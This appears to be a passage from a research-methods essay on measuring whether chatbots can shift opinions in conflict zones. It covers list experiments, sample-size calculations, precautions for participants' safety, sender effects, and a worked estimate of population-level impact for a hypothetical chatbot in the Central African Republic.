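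A list experiment measures opinions without asking anyone to reveal theirs. Researchers give half the participants four harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half get the same four statements plus a sensitive one, such as "The government should begin peace talks". If the first half agree with 1.9 statements on average and the second half with 2.3, about 40 per cent agree with the sensitive one. In the example, the result would be 40 per cent with or without the chatbot, so researchers would see that the chatbot had changed only how open people were about their views.

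The method assumes that people count honestly and that the sensitive statement doesn't change their answers to the others. It also doesn't protect someone who agrees with all five statements, so researchers should include a statement that almost everybody rejects.

The main drawback is lower precision. To test persuasion, researchers need both lists in both the treatment and control groups. If the counts have a standard deviation of 1, detecting a 10-point change in hidden support takes 7.84 × 4 ÷ 0.1² = 3,136 people in each of the four groups, or 12,544 in total. A direct yes-or-no question would take at most 784 people altogether. With chatbots, the list also can't hide an opinion that the person has just typed into a stored chat.

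Behaviour can reveal opinions that people won't state, especially if researchers count actions across a whole area, as the radio studies did with tips and returning fighters. But the action must be safe, and signing a petition under one's own name could be more dangerous than answering the survey. Calling an anonymous helpline or donating from a survey bonus is less risky. Even then, fear may keep people from acting, so inaction is weak evidence that they disagree.

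### What a sound test would need

Before running a test in a conflict setting, researchers should work out how it could hurt someone. They should assume that a soldier, a neighbour or a relative might read the chat. They can let people use a shared device at a clinic or community centre, delete transcripts after coding them, and avoid asking for personal details that could identify someone in a small group. The chatbot should never urge people to do something risky, and someone nearby should have the authority to stop the trial if participants receive threats.

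Local partners can judge those risks better than a distant research team, and they also affect who takes part. Konya and colleagues worked through the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network that the participants' organisations belonged to, and held separate discussions with each side before a joint one. They expected unequal numbers of participants from each side, so one of their methods ranked each statement by its support in the group that liked it least. Researchers testing persuasion could similarly report the effect on each side separately.

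Even in grammatical text, a place name or a word for the fighting can show which side a speaker is on, so a model's ordinary vocabulary may act as an unintended source cue. Konya and colleagues avoided even widely used terms, such as "occupation", in their account. Before a trial, native speakers from each community should read sample conversations and mark any wording that sounds foreign or partisan. Botzenhardt and colleagues recommend a small pilot of any translated questionnaire, and a final question about who the participant thinks sent the interviewer.

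The follow-up should come at least several months later, and researchers should contact an untreated control group on the same days so that an attack or a ceasefire affects both groups' answers. A disguised follow-up like Walter's may be unsuitable, because an unexplained message from a stranger could frighten people in a war. The local partner may have to contact participants openly instead.

To find out whether the sender matters, researchers should vary both the sender and the conversation. One group has a persuasive chat presented by a local organisation, and a second has the same chat presented by a foreign one. Two control groups have an unrelated chat, with one group for each sender. Both organisations must be involved in the study, so that participants are told the truth about the sender. With a standard deviation of 20 points at follow-up, detecting a 5-point difference between the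 two senders' persuasive effects takes 7.84 × 4 × 20² ÷ 5² = 502 people per group. If only half of the participants return for the follow-up, researchers have to recruit about 4,000 in total.

### Which unknown matters most

We can estimate the effect on a whole population by multiplying the share of people a chatbot can reach, the share of those people who have a real conversation with it, the immediate effect, and the share of that effect that lasts.

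The example is a hypothetical chatbot in the Central African Republic that encourages people to accept displaced neighbours back. The table gives a low, middle and high value for each factor, with retention measured after three months. All the values are assumptions, including those taken from other studies.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High | Basis for the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 10% | 20% | 26% | High: everyone with a smartphone gets an invitation. Others: guesses |
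| Engagement | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | Low: American voters who joined the basic income study. Middle: campaign texts. High: a guess for a trusted local partner |
| Immediate effect | 3 points | 9 points | 13 points | Low: American messages on immigration. Middle: British policy chats. High: the Kenyan roleplay |
| Retention | 14% | 25% | 50% | Low: newer models after five to ten months. Others: guesses |

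The smartphone figure comes from a 2024 survey that Fondation Hirondelle cites. With the middle values, the average change across all adults is

0.20 × 0.01 × 9 × 0.25 = 0.0045 points.

In a town of 100,000 adults, 200 people would have a conversation and be about 2 points more accepting three months later. Raising one factor from its low to its high value, with the others fixed, multiplies the result by 2.6 for reach, 4.3 for the immediate effect, 3.6 for retention and 100 for engagement. The size of the result therefore depends far more on engagement than on any other unknown. Researchers can measure engagement without persuading anyone, by inviting people to use a chatbot for something harmless, such as health advice, and counting how many do. This would give a high estimate for conversations about the conflict, because fewer people may want to have them.

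With all four high values, the average change is only 0.17 points. A radio programme that half of all adults heard would match that if it had a lasting effect of 0.34 points on its listeners. Radio has an advantage in this country because 75 per cent of people aged 15 and over listen every day, according to Fondation Hirondelle (2024). A chatbot might be more useful for helping the station's staff draft programmes or answer listeners' questions.

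The immediate effect is the only factor that could be negative. If people distrust the sender enough to shift their views in the opposite direction, wider reach and higher engagement would spread the harm. Researchers should therefore check the direction of the effect on each side in a small, closely supervised trial before anyone tries to reach more people.
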